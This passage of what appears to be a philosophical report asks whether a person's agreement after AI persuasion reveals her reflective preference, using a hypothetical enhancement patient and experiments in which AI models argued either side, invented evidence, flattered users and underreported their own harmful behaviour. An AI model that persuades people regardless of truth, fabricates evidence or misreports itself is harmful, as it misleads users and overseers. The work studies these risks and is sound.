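Ines's question has a difficulty that Lonnie's lacks, because idealizing her already enhances her. Like Railton's A+, the fully informed self that Shemmer discusses has greater intellectual capacities than the actual person, and it has also experienced all the lives available to that person. Consulting such a self about cognitive enhancement assumes that a more powerful mind is the better judge. Ines may be refusing enhancement because she doubts this. She can accept that an enhanced Ines would know more and still distrust what her enhanced self would come to care about.

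One reply, following Railton, is that the idealized Ines only advises the actual Ines, and may well advise her against the treatment. This answers the crudest form of the worry, in which the idealized Ines recommends enhancement simply because she would hate to lose her own. But the reply changes only the question she is asked, and she still answers it with an enhanced mind.

*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) gives a reason to think this matters. Norlin (1995), in a review of the article, illustrates it with someone who freely points out her friends' faults. To fully understand how this affects her friends, her idealized adviser has to be able to feel for them. The adviser's advice will then reflect an empathy she lacks, and she may not care about the advice, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie because an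 imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

In Ines's case, the capacity in question is the one the clinic sells. The adviser needs an enhanced intellect to understand the enhanced life from the inside. She may come to love forms of thought that Ines cannot follow, and want them for Ines for that reason. The bias could also run the other way. A mind with unlimited powers might find Ines almost as limited after the treatment as before it, and think the improvement too small to justify any risk. Carlsmith asks what an ant would value if it had full information, and he doubts that a galaxy-sized mind built up from an ant would have much authority over what the ant should want. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) called the whole approach unworkable. One of his objections, as crazy88 and the post's other author report it, is that an adviser used to perfection, like the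 idealized self of the man who dreaded becoming stupider, might judge the actual person better off dead.

Rosati argued that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, although she may hold ideals about what kind of person to be that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by counting these ideals among her motives. On that view, if Ines admires people who accept their limits, any acceptable procedure has to start from that admiration as well as from her curiosity. The adviser is then more recognizably hers at the outset, but the admiration may not survive the growth in her powers.

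Norlin suggested a more modest standard, that full information means everything the person is capable of knowing. Carlsmith similarly imagines a ghost of himself that has unlimited patience, can travel anywhere in space and time, and can replay events to see how they would have gone otherwise. The ghost is not much smarter than he is and can't understand anything he couldn't. He says he trusts it more for that reason, and that his trust would fade as he imagined it becoming more alien. A ghost of Ines could follow a thousand patients and a thousand refusers for the rest of their lives without using an enhanced mind.

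The ghost is a fairer judge of Ines's question because it does not presuppose that enhancement is an improvement. But it could not know what it is like to think with an enhanced mind, which may be the main thing the treatment offers. So anyone idealizing Ines has to choose between a judge who cannot fully understand one of the options and a judge who is already enhanced. The two judges would agree, however, on Lonnie's question about the milk.

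The ghost and the unlimited adviser may well disagree on Ines's question, and each would have a fair complaint against the other. Enhancement therefore adds a source of indeterminacy beyond those that affect everybody. If both recommended the treatment, the observer could be much more confident that Ines has a single idealized preference, which is to accept it.

### Whether later approval would settle it

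Ines may not be able to settle the matter by looking back. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a choice between working on a paper and going to a film. She sees that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should. This is good reasoning. But someone might argue the same way for joining the army reserves. They don't mind being a little lazy now, and they like their tendency to challenge authority. The army would make them tough and respectful of authority, and they would come to value the change. Harman thinks this later gladness does not show that they should join.

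The principle behind such arguments is roughly that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when you will be no worse placed to know or to judge, you should have that preference now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and a better-placed future self is in effect an expert on it. Harman argues that the principle fails for preferences, because what it is reasonable to prefer changes with the people we love and with who we have become. A fourteen-year-old who has a baby will love the child and reasonably be glad that she had it, even though it was a mistake not to wait. If she waits, she will have a different child in her twenties and be glad of that, so by the same reasoning she should both have a baby now and not have one now.

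Ines could easily be in this position. If she accepted, she might become absorbed in work she couldn't have done before and be unable to imagine wanting her old mind back. If she refused, she might be just as attached to the life and friendships that her unenhanced mind made possible. Harman says that being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been can defeat this kind of reasoning, and this could affect both versions of Ines. If she would almost certainly be glad after accepting whether or not her idealized preference was to accept, her gladness has a likelihood ratio close to 1, just as her yes did.

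Comparing how glad Ines would be either way does not help much. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and can barely balance her family and career. A fifth child would leave all of them considerably worse off. Yet Mary would be more intensely glad to have had the child than to have been prudent, because love stirs more passion than prudence does. An enhanced Ines might also be more eloquent about her satisfaction than an unenhanced one, which would make the comparison even less reliable.

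Howard (2015) argues in *Transforming Others* that later attitudes can guide a choice, but only when we compare the attitudes that would follow from every option. If Ines would be glad she accepted and would regret refusing, the case for accepting would be strong. If she would be glad either way, the comparison is inconclusive. Howard adds that the options need not then be equally good, but the decision has to rest on something else. Harman has doubts even about cases where someone would be glad of one option and regret the other, because reasonable aversions might lead people to regret the better choice, but leaves open whether any such aversions exist.

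It also matters how Ines would come to be glad of the treatment. Howard discusses a case from John Rawls in which a psychiatrist's treatment causes a patient to give up a philosophical belief and later to endorse the treatment. Rawls thought the endorsement irrelevant. Howard thinks he concluded this too quickly, because the treatment might simply implant the approval, or it might lead the patient over time to values that she can defend on independent grounds. If enhanced Ines could point to discoveries that even her old self would have admired, her approval would deserve more weight than if the treatment merely made its recipients content with it. Another reason for caution is that the treatment is irreversible. People sometimes come to prefer whatever they are stuck with, and Ines could not undo the enhancement, though if she refused it she could presumably return to the clinic later.

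She cannot easily settle the question by imagination either. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences are transformative, meaning that people cannot know what they are like beforehand and that they change what people care about. A radical enhancement would probably be one. Howard replies that people can still predict their later attitudes from the testimony of others who have been through something similar. Ines could ask a hundred patients and a hundred refusers. This might let her predict accurately how she would feel after each choice, which would be very useful if one group regretted its choice. If both groups were content, their answers would not settle the question, and they may be content partly because each group chose what it already wanted.

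In an example from Carlsmith, almost everyone who spends time in a bliss-inducing machine comes to regard that time as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. These signals are of the same kind as those from travel, good food or romantic love. You now care more about other things, but you learn that you too would be converted if you tried a machine. The users' testimony doesn't settle whether the machine would distort your values or show you how good the experience really is. Carlsmith treats persuasion that works regardless of its content as suspect, so a machine that could instil any conviction would not raise this question in the same form. But this machine works through an experience that really is pleasant.

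He argues more generally that a person's approval of the procedure that idealized them doesn't show that the procedure was a good one. Someone who brainwashed you into maximizing paperclips could probably also get you to regard the brainwashing as the moment you saw the light. "Self-ratification is too cheap," he concludes. An enhanced Ines might say that enhancement was the right way to find out what she wanted, but very different procedures could also win her approval. Her disapproval would be stronger evidence, because she would be rejecting the process that had shaped her.

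Sobel argued that it is hard for anyone to live two lives and then judge impartially between them. As crazy88 and a co-author summarize the argument, some lives can be judged only by living them, but living one can make a person unable to experience another without bias. The most plausible solution is to have the judge live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be quite unlike living it, and the process might drive the judge insane. Rosati's related doubt, in Norlin's summary, is that an adviser who could fully appreciate very different lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer one of them. Norlin fairly objects that this shows only that such a person is hard to imagine.

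For Ines, the judge would also need either an enhanced or an ordinary mind when the memories came back. If her mind were enhanced, she would see her ordinary life as something she had outgrown, and if it were ordinary, she could not hold on to the thoughts that made the enhanced life worth having. A parliament avoids the amnesia by giving each life its own representative, but then no member has lived both lives, and the enhanced and unenhanced Ines may each vote for the life she knows.

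## Experiments in which AI moved people in both directions

So far, this report has assumed that the AI could bring Ines to either answer. In several of the experiments described here, researchers tested something similar by picking a question that people were unsure about, having an AI argue for one answer with some of them and for the opposite answer with others, and comparing how far the two groups moved. None of the experiments concerned enhancement or any other irreversible step.

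### Arguing for and against the same theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only participants who rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a 0 to 100 scale. A language model then argued for or against the theory, usually for five to ten minutes. The researchers chose uncertain people because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, which would have made the two directions hard to compare.

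In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had no safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between these shifts was small enough to be due to chance. Participants started at about 55 and ended near 69 or 43, so on average they leaned towards whichever side the researchers had assigned the AI. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

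The table gives the average change in belief, in points, for each model that mostly argued the side it was given.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

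Very large changes of mind were less evenly balanced between the two directions. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points in the AI's direction, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Since most of the theories were false, a shift that large was more than twice as likely when the AI was arguing for the truth. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because someone who starts at 55 has ten points more room to fall than to rise. But if the pattern is real, a very large change of mind is somewhat better evidence than a small one that the AI was arguing for the truth.

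Participants showed little sign of noticing when the AI misled them. Those who heard the case for the theory rated the AI's arguments more highly than those who heard the case against it, and said the AI gave them more new information. Both groups found the AI about equally unbiased.

Afterwards, the researchers told the people who had heard the case for the theory that the AI had probably misled them, and a second AI rebutted the first AI's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, one participant who was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour went from a belief of 49 to 99 after the AI argued for the theory, and then to 10 after the correction. That comes close to moving one person both ways, but the second AI had large advantages. It was usually arguing for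 the truth, and its listeners had just learned that the first AI was unreliable. They had also already heard the opposite case, so the second AI's success does not show how far it could have moved them at the start.

The fourth experiment also measured willingness to post publicly, which is closer to a decision than a belief rating is. Besides rating their belief, 1,272 people wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When the AI argued for the theory, no model raised the share who would post in its favour by more than 9 points, even though three of the four models had moved private belief strongly in both directions. People may be more careful about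 what they say in public than about how they rate their beliefs in private. Signing a consent form is a commitment, as posting is, so an AI that could move Ines's opinion equally far in both directions might not have equal power over her decision.

### How much the truth helps

In the third experiment, 818 people talked to standard GPT-4o, but this time Costello and colleagues had told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against the theory, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued in favor. The share of false claims in its case for the theory fell from 23% to 6%.

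Part of this drop came from the AI failing to argue its side. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to support the theory, it did not try to, and it often argued against the theory once it began setting out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the AI did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as without the instruction. It could no longer make things up, but it could still pick suggestive facts and leave out context, much as Yudkowsky's clever arguer did with the boxes. The researchers did not preregister this experiment separately, and they call its results exploratory.

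GPT-5.2, a newer model, behaved like this without any such instruction. When the researchers told it to argue for the theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Someone who saw only the changes in belief might conclude that people resist false theories, but most participants had not heard the case for one.

The accuracy instruction helped because the theories were mostly false, so an AI limited to accurate claims had less good material to use in arguing for them. The instruction might help Ines much less. There may be many true, relevant reasons both for accepting the treatment and for refusing it, and an AI that states only facts could still choose which ones to present.

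Jones and colleagues, who found that people learn to distrust a bad adviser only if they see the correct answers, also tested whether true answers are easier to argue for. Participants answered puzzles, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size, and an AI then argued against their answers. In 677 conversations where participants could not tell from the AI's earlier record whether it was now right, it persuaded them 81% of the time when arguing for the true answer and 71% when arguing for the false one.

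This advantage grew with people's confidence. The researchers estimated it at about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's estimated success rate fell from 82% to 60% against people who had been right, but only from 83% to 77% against people who had been wrong. The analysis was exploratory, but a plausible explanation is that people who are confident and right often know something that helps them see what is wrong with the AI's case.

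Even so, confidence protected people only partly. In the final round of another experiment, the AI always argued against a correct answer that the participant was about 95% sure of. In conversation, it talked 42% of participants out of their answer.

If idealized preferences behave like correct answers, a firm refusal that matches what Ines would want on reflection should be harder to overturn than an equally firm one that doesn't. Her eventual yes would then be some evidence that the refusal was mistaken. If she was wavering from the start, the results suggest that the AI would succeed about equally often whether or not the refusal matched what she would want on reflection. But people who are right about a puzzle can draw on what they know about the world. It is less clear what Ines could draw on when deciding how much weight to give two things she cares about.

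A fourth experiment, by Jones and colleagues, compared GPT-5 with human advisers and provides real success rates for a version of the observer's calculation. In the final round, the human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the true answer and 33% of the time when arguing for the false one. Being persuaded by a human therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favour of the answer being true. The AI's rates were 78% and 63%, a ratio of about 1.2. As with the clinic's AI and its counsellor, the AI persuaded more people, but its success was weaker evidence that the answer was true. The experiment was too small to rule out that the two ratios differed only by chance.

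### Moving what people value

Ines's refusal may rest on her values as much as on her beliefs. The closest evidence on values comes from *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from whatever would produce the best outcome overall. In their first experiment, 124 people judged twenty moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone once more.

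In each dilemma, people judged whether a harmful act was acceptable. The act would do more good than harm in ten of the dilemmas, but not in the other ten. Someone who rejects the act in every dilemma has a strong rule-based inclination, while someone who accepts it only when it would do more good than harm has a strong outcome-based one. The researchers compared each person's answers across the two sets to score the two inclinations separately.

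The rule-based chatbot raised people's average rule-based score from −0.23 to 0.60, and the outcome-based chatbot raised the outcome-based score from −0.24 to 0.60. Each change was about one standard deviation of the scores across people. Two weeks later the scores were 0.37 and 0.44, so roughly three quarters of the change had lasted. The dilemmas were the same each time, so some participants may have remembered the verdicts they had reached with the chatbot, though Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit this.

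The experiment scored the two inclinations separately, and each chatbot strengthened one while leaving the other roughly unchanged. That is a weaker result than moving people up and down a single scale, but it may be closer to the situation of Ines, who is torn between her curiosity and her loyalty to her friends. An AI that could strengthen either one could tip her decision without weakening the other.

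Influence of this kind may also reach questions that the AI never mentions. In a second experiment, 274 Americans talked through the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or judged them alone, then rated eleven proposed policies, including compulsory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The researchers estimated that the rule-based chatbot, by strengthening people's rule-based inclination, made them less willing to vote for any of the eleven. They had expected this, because someone worried about breaking a moral rule may prefer to leave things as they are. The outcome-based chatbot had no comparable effect. These estimates cover only the influence that passed through people's moral inclinations, not the chatbots' total effect on their views. But they suggest that an AI could make Ines more reluctant to accept the treatment by discussing ethics in general.

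In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 younger and 74 older adults in Japan about two dilemmas in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one, either by pulling a switch or by pushing a man off a footbridge. People who approved of the sacrifice then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing arguments against it, and people who disapproved watched it produce arguments for it. Afterwards, 32% reversed their verdict on the switch and 37% on the footbridge. Those who had found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse.

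Because these percentages combine both kinds of reversal, they do not show that ChatGPT was persuasive in both directions. In the footbridge case, 35 people had approved of pushing the man and 48 changed their minds, so at least 13 must have switched from disapproval to approval. In the switch case, 84 had approved, 46 had disapproved and 42 changed their minds, so all 42 could have moved in the same direction. The researchers also had no control group that answered twice without hearing a counterargument, so some people might have changed their answers anyway.

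People's views about everyday choices also moved in both directions. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used cases such as one where someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would fetch $300 online. In their second experiment, 490 people in the UK said what should be done, consulted an AI adviser about other problems, and then answered again after reading its advice on the original case. Selfish advice moved answers about 18 points towards selfishness on a 100-point scale. Altruistic advice moved them 6 to 11 points towards altruism, perhaps because people already lean that way in these cases and so have less room to move.

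For half of these participants, the researchers made the adviser incompetent. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. People trusted this adviser much less, but its later advice on the laptop or a similar case moved them about as much as the competent adviser's did. Ines might likewise say that she distrusts the clinic's AI and still be influenced by it.

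### Whether the reasons did the work

In the third experiment by Landes and colleagues, 663 people received only selfish advice. The advice came with sensible reasons, a restatement of the dilemma, or absurd reasons. One absurd reason was that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. Advice without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness, and adding sensible reasons had no detectable further effect. Advice with absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points in the opposite direction. The researchers had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it. They suggest that people may check advice for obvious faults and follow it if they find none.

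Persuasion is content-independent if it would have worked for any conclusion. Going along with whatever an adviser recommends comes close to this, since the adviser could recommend either side. The exception is a conclusion that the adviser cannot support without saying something absurd. A superhuman arguer would rarely have that problem, whether it was arguing for the enhancement or against it.

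The experiment tested only four sentences of advice about a minor dilemma, and a full conversation seems to persuade people more than a bare recommendation does. Jones and colleagues had an AI dispute correct answers that people were sure of. Conversation changed 42% of the answers, compared with 17% for a one-line message stating the AI's answer.

The persuasive effect that conversation adds may still have little to do with how good the reasons are. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and that inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. When they limited the AI to messages as short and slow as a human's, it made about 12 such claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no longer more persuasive than the debaters they had coached. Among the tactics that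 Jones and colleagues counted, flattery was the most consistently associated with success, though they could not tell whether it caused the agreement or merely accompanied it. But an AI could flatter Ines and give her many claims whichever answer it was arguing for.

### How strong the effects are and how long they last

The best measure of AI's current persuasive strength comes from experiments comparing it with expert human persuaders. In the studies of policy opinions by Hackenburg and colleagues, the debaters voted for the British policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and every persuader then argued for the same ten positions. The results therefore don't show whether the AI could have argued the other side equally well. In conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, the AI shifted people's opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Of those who began by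 opposing the position it argued for, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, the AI raised more than three times as much extra money as professional fundraisers did, though each participant had only £1 to give.

These effects are large for a short conversation but well below the 92% success rate in Ines's example. Only the puzzles produced rates that high, and only in some conditions. In the final round of a no-feedback experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants changed about 89% of the answers the AI disputed. But their confidence in those answers averaged only 23%, and some might have answered differently on a second attempt anyway.

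The effects on policy opinions also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared too. Policy opinions may therefore drift back even after a very persuasive conversation, but this would do little to protect Ines, who would need to stay persuaded only until the clinic had carried out the treatment.

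### From two groups to one person

The persuade-either-way problem is about a single person, but these experiments mostly compare averages. Suppose half of the participants in the first conspiracy experiment would have moved 27 points towards their theory if the AI argued for it, and not at all if it argued against it. Suppose the other half would have moved 24 points away from their theory if the AI argued against it, and not at all if it argued for it. The averages would be almost exactly those that Costello and colleagues found, yet the AI could not have moved anyone in both directions. Each participant's reaction would also be informative, because it would show which group they belonged to.

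There is some evidence against this extreme possibility. The researchers used participants' characteristics to estimate how much each person's response depended on whether the AI argued for or against the theory. The estimated difference was about 18 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39 points in the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, which suggests that the same kinds of people were open to both cases, though it does not prove that the same individuals were.

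High success rates would show more about how many people would follow the AI either way. Suppose that each person would react in a definite way to each argument, and that 80% would end up saying yes if the AI argued for yes, while 70% would end up saying no if it argued for no. Then at least 50% would give whichever answer the AI argued for, because the two groups add up to 150% and must overlap. In general, the share who would follow the AI either way is at least the sum of the two success rates minus 100%, and at most the smaller of the two rates.

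For people who start out opposed, as Ines does, the second rate is probably high, because the AI only has to keep them where they are. In the policy experiments, 48% of opponents changed sides. None of them heard an AI defend the view they already held, but if 95% would have kept that view after hearing one, then between 43% and 48% would have ended up on whichever side the AI took. If the same were true of people who refuse enhancement, an AI no stronger than the ones already tested could persuade nearly half of them either way. Those who could be persuaded either way would make up at least 89% of the people who said yes.

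## Asking whether the arguer could have persuaded the person of the opposite

Researchers compare groups of people because nobody can hear the same question argued for the first time twice. An observer who cares only about Ines has no second group, but can still ask whether the AI that persuaded her to accept could have persuaded her to refuse. This is the counterfactual test, and it doesn't involve actually trying to persuade her to refuse. It is one kind of symmetry test, meaning any check that compares how well an arguer can persuade a person of one answer with how well it can persuade them of the opposite. Ines's agreement fails the counterfactual test if the AI could have persuaded her to refuse, and passes otherwise.

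### Setting up the question

The observer imagines Ines as she was just before the conversation and asks whether the arguer could have persuaded her of the opposite. The arguer should have the same time, the same knowledge of Ines and the same freedom to mislead on both sides. How these conditions are set can determine the result. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o was about equally persuasive for and against conspiracy theories when it could invent evidence, but much more persuasive against them when told to use only accurate claims. An AI like that could fail the test if it may invent evidence and pass if it may not. For Ines, the observer should use the rule the AI was following when it persuaded her.

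Refusing is an awkward opposite for Ines, because she was already refusing. Out of 100 people in her position, 33 say yes to the clinic's counsellor. If 95 of the 100 would still refuse after hearing a case for refusal, then at least 28 of those 33 would have given whichever answer the counsellor argued for. Yet a yes to the counsellor is good evidence for H, the hypothesis that Ines's idealized preference is to accept, raising its probability from 40% to 73%. Almost any refuser who changes their mind could instead have kept refusing, so this version of the question shows very little about the arguer's power.

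It is better to ask whether the AI could have left Ines as firmly against the treatment as it left her in favour. If she was adamantly against it from the start, the AI had no room to push her further that way. The observer would then have to imagine someone like her who leans just as strongly towards accepting it, and ask whether the AI could have talked that person out of it.

The test also needs a threshold for "could." An AI that would have persuaded her of the opposite on one evening in fifty could have done so in some sense, but that is no reason to discount her agreement. We can say that her agreement fails the test if the AI would have succeeded more often than not.

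### Why it matters that the arguer could have done the opposite

One reason to care about the answer is that Carlsmith is suspicious of persuasion that works regardless of its content, an idea he discussed with the researcher Carl Shulman. Carlsmith's examples are a fiery orator named Bob and a complex pattern of pixels, either of which might be able to convince you of anything.

The usual reason to distrust such persuasion is that it doesn't track the truth. If Bob can convince you that two plus two is five as easily as that it is four, your being convinced is no evidence about arithmetic. Carlsmith points out that this reason doesn't apply to values if there is no independent truth about them. But the observer can still use it if Ines has a single idealized preference, because her answer can then match that preference or fail to, even if her own psychology determines what the preference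 is.

Persuasion can depend heavily on evidence and still work for either conclusion. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which several versions of an AI argued against conspiracy theories. Cutting the length of its replies by about half and warning people that it would try to persuade them had no clear effect. An AI that supplied facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade still lowered belief by about 12 points. The exception was an AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, which suggests that much of the effect came from evidence. But GPT-4o also used what looked like evidence when it raised belief in conspiracy theories. An arguer that can find or invent evidence for either side is as undiscriminating as Bob, even though it persuades by giving reasons.

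### A warning that would always sound

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk, discussed using a similar test as a defence. Dai imagined that your AI receives a message for you from a friend, with a new moral argument relevant to a decision you are about to make. A hostile AI may have persuaded your friend and be using them to reach you. Dai argued that your AI would need to distinguish well-intentioned philosophy from philosophy optimized for persuasion. Otherwise, incautious people would fall for such messages, and cautious people would have to stop discussing philosophy with anyone else.

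Shah thought your AI might be able to help without knowing how the letter came about. It might know of persuasive counterarguments that the letter left out, and tell you that the letter looked one-sided. Or it might tell you that you could have received other letters that would have convinced you of the opposite, and ask whether you still wanted to read this one. He conceded that you would be in trouble if the letter persuaded your AI too and it knew of no counterarguments, but he saw no particular reason to expect that.

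Dai replied that people also fall for bad counterarguments, so the AI would always know of some persuasive ones that the letter had left out, and would always give the warning. You also couldn't safely read the counterarguments to see which side was better, because an AI that can find persuasive arguments for anything might convince you of something false. An incautious reader who looked at them could end up worse off than without the warning.

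Shah said he broadly agreed with Dai's points and that they disagreed mostly about numbers. He thought AI persuasion was about a hundred times less likely to be an existential risk than a failure to align AI with what its users intend, while Dai put the ratio at between one and five. One of Shah's reasons was that the danger requires AI to be better at persuading people than at defending them, unless people choose not to defend themselves. Dai's reply is a reason to think defence is harder, because an attacker needs only one argument that works on you, while a defender has to tell you which of those arguments are sound.

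Shah's warning covers every letter you might have received, including letters that only a superhuman AI could write. By that standard, even an honest friend's letter would fail. The counterfactual test avoids some of these false alarms because it is limited to what the actual arguer could have done. The counsellor could not have produced the AI's best case against the treatment, so a yes to the counsellor may pass the test. This limit does not help when the actual arguer is superhuman.

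Medical ethicists face a milder form of the same problem. A doctor can describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and some patients will agree to it under only one of these descriptions. Hanna (2011), in *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects*, discussed how such reversals between equally informative descriptions threaten patients' consent. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* replies that these effects are ubiquitous but do not generally invalidate consent, and *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent* (2015) argues, against Hanna, that being prone to reversals does not invalidate it either. Chwang (2015) thinks that if ignorance invalidates medical consent, framing effects do too. He rejects several remedies, including appealing to counterfactual consent and disclosing every frame, and would rather rid patients of the bias.

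These writers disagree about whether consent is valid, a separate question from whether it is good evidence of what a patient would want on reflection, but they face a difficulty like the one Dai raised. If almost every treatment has good and bad sides that a doctor can stress, a rule that rejects consent whenever the patient might have refused had the treatment been described differently will reject good decisions along with bad ones.

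### What the false alarms cost

Here, a persuasion is good if it brings someone to the answer their idealized preference supports, and bad if it brings them to the other answer. Ines's yes came from a good persuasion if H is true and a bad one otherwise. The test helps the observer only to the extent that bad persuasions fail it more often than good ones.

Suppose, using made-up rates, that for a moderate arguer like the counsellor, 80% of bad persuasions and 20% of good ones fail the test. After Ines says yes to the counsellor, the odds of H are 8 to 3. A failure is four times as likely if the persuasion was bad, so it divides those odds by four, leaving 2 to 3. That is a probability of 40%, the same as the observer started with, so the failure exactly cancels the evidence from her yes. A pass multiplies the odds by four and raises the probability to 91%.

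Suppose that 99% of the superhuman AI's bad persuasions fail the test and 97% of its good ones do. Good persuasions then fail almost as often as bad ones, so the observer learns almost nothing from a failure.

| Who persuaded Ines | Probability of H after her yes | After a yes that fails the test | After a yes that passes | How often a yes passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellor | 73% | 40% | 91% | 64% |
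| AI | 41% | 41% | 68% | 2% |

The test works well on the counsellor, because whether the counsellor could have turned Ines firmly against the treatment depends a good deal on what she would want on reflection. But the counsellor's successes were fairly good evidence to begin with. The observer most needs help with the AI, and there the test is of little use, because the AI's ability to turn her against the treatment hardly depends on what she would want on reflection.

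The failures in the AI's row accurately record what it could have done, but we learn more from them about the AI than about Ines. That can be useful to someone who doesn't know what kind of arguer she met. Suppose the observer knows only that she exchanged messages with someone at the clinic, who was equally likely to be the counsellor or the AI. Her yes then raises the probability of H to 50%. If her answer fails the test, the probability falls to 41%. If it passes, the probability rises to 90%, largely because she was then almost certainly talking to the counsellor. Dai's reader similarly doesn't know whether a letter contains a friend's own thoughts or the work of a hostile AI.

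The observer could try to restore the test's power by imagining a weaker AI and asking whether it could have persuaded Ines of either answer in ten minutes, using only facts she could check. If it could have got a yes but not a firm no, that would favour H. But this evidence would come from a prediction about how Ines responds to a restricted arguer, so it would be just as strong if her real conversation had never taken place.

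### Who could answer the question

This test requires predicting how a conversation that never took place would have gone. Language models are poor at predicting their own behaviour, so the AI may not be a reliable source for that prediction, even though it predicted Ines's reactions well enough to change her mind. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared the self-predictions of 12 models from six labs with their actual behaviour in nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, and another measured how it behaved under pressure to lie.

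When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but their predictions about capable AI agents in general matched their own behaviour no worse (0.28). The models also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than the rates for AI agents in general. None of the evaluations measured persuasive power, but an AI that says it could never have talked Ines into the opposite answer may be giving a rosy account of AI systems rather than a report about itself.

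A separate model that saw how a model had behaved in other situations predicted that model's behaviour with a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the model's own predictions from the same record. The average behaviour of the other models was a better predictor than either, with a correlation of 0.53. This suggests that the observer should ask how often similar AIs have persuaded similar people in each direction, instead of relying on the AI's predictions about itself.

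A separate AI could also study the conversation and estimate how easily Ines gave way. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested how well models can do this. In the study, 1,035 people discussed everyday problems, such as loneliness or whether to start investing, with an AI that in some conditions had a hidden aim. Four models then read each transcript, along with the person's initial rating of a related belief, and predicted the final rating. One of the four was GPT-4o, which had also held the conversations. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46.

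That is well above chance, but the individual predictions were poor. Beliefs changed by just under 16 points on average on a 100-point scale, so always predicting no change would have given an average error of the same size. The best model's average error was about 14 points. Personality scores and demographic details barely helped. Shen and colleagues also tried four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, which gave nine measures. Eight had no reliable relation to how much people's beliefs changed, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had only a weak one. Stronger models now exist and may do better. But the tested models had the transcript of the conversation whose effect they were predicting, while the counterfactual test would require an AI to imagine the other conversation first.

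The remaining candidate is a model of Ines herself. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked this "digital twin" to answer new questions as that person would. Across 19 studies, the twins' answers correlated with the people's own at about 0.20 on average. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites more favourable results, in which twins predicted people's answers about 86% to 88% as accurately as the people's own earlier answers did.

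These figures can both be right, because a twin can be accurate by giving the answers that most people give. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, twins given all 500 answers were no more accurate on average than those given only demographic facts such as age, education and religion. The correlation measures how well twins capture differences between people, which is more relevant to a question about one person. The twins were also too rational, so a twin of Ines might resist a manipulative argument that would have persuaded her. Her agreement would then pass the test when it should have failed.

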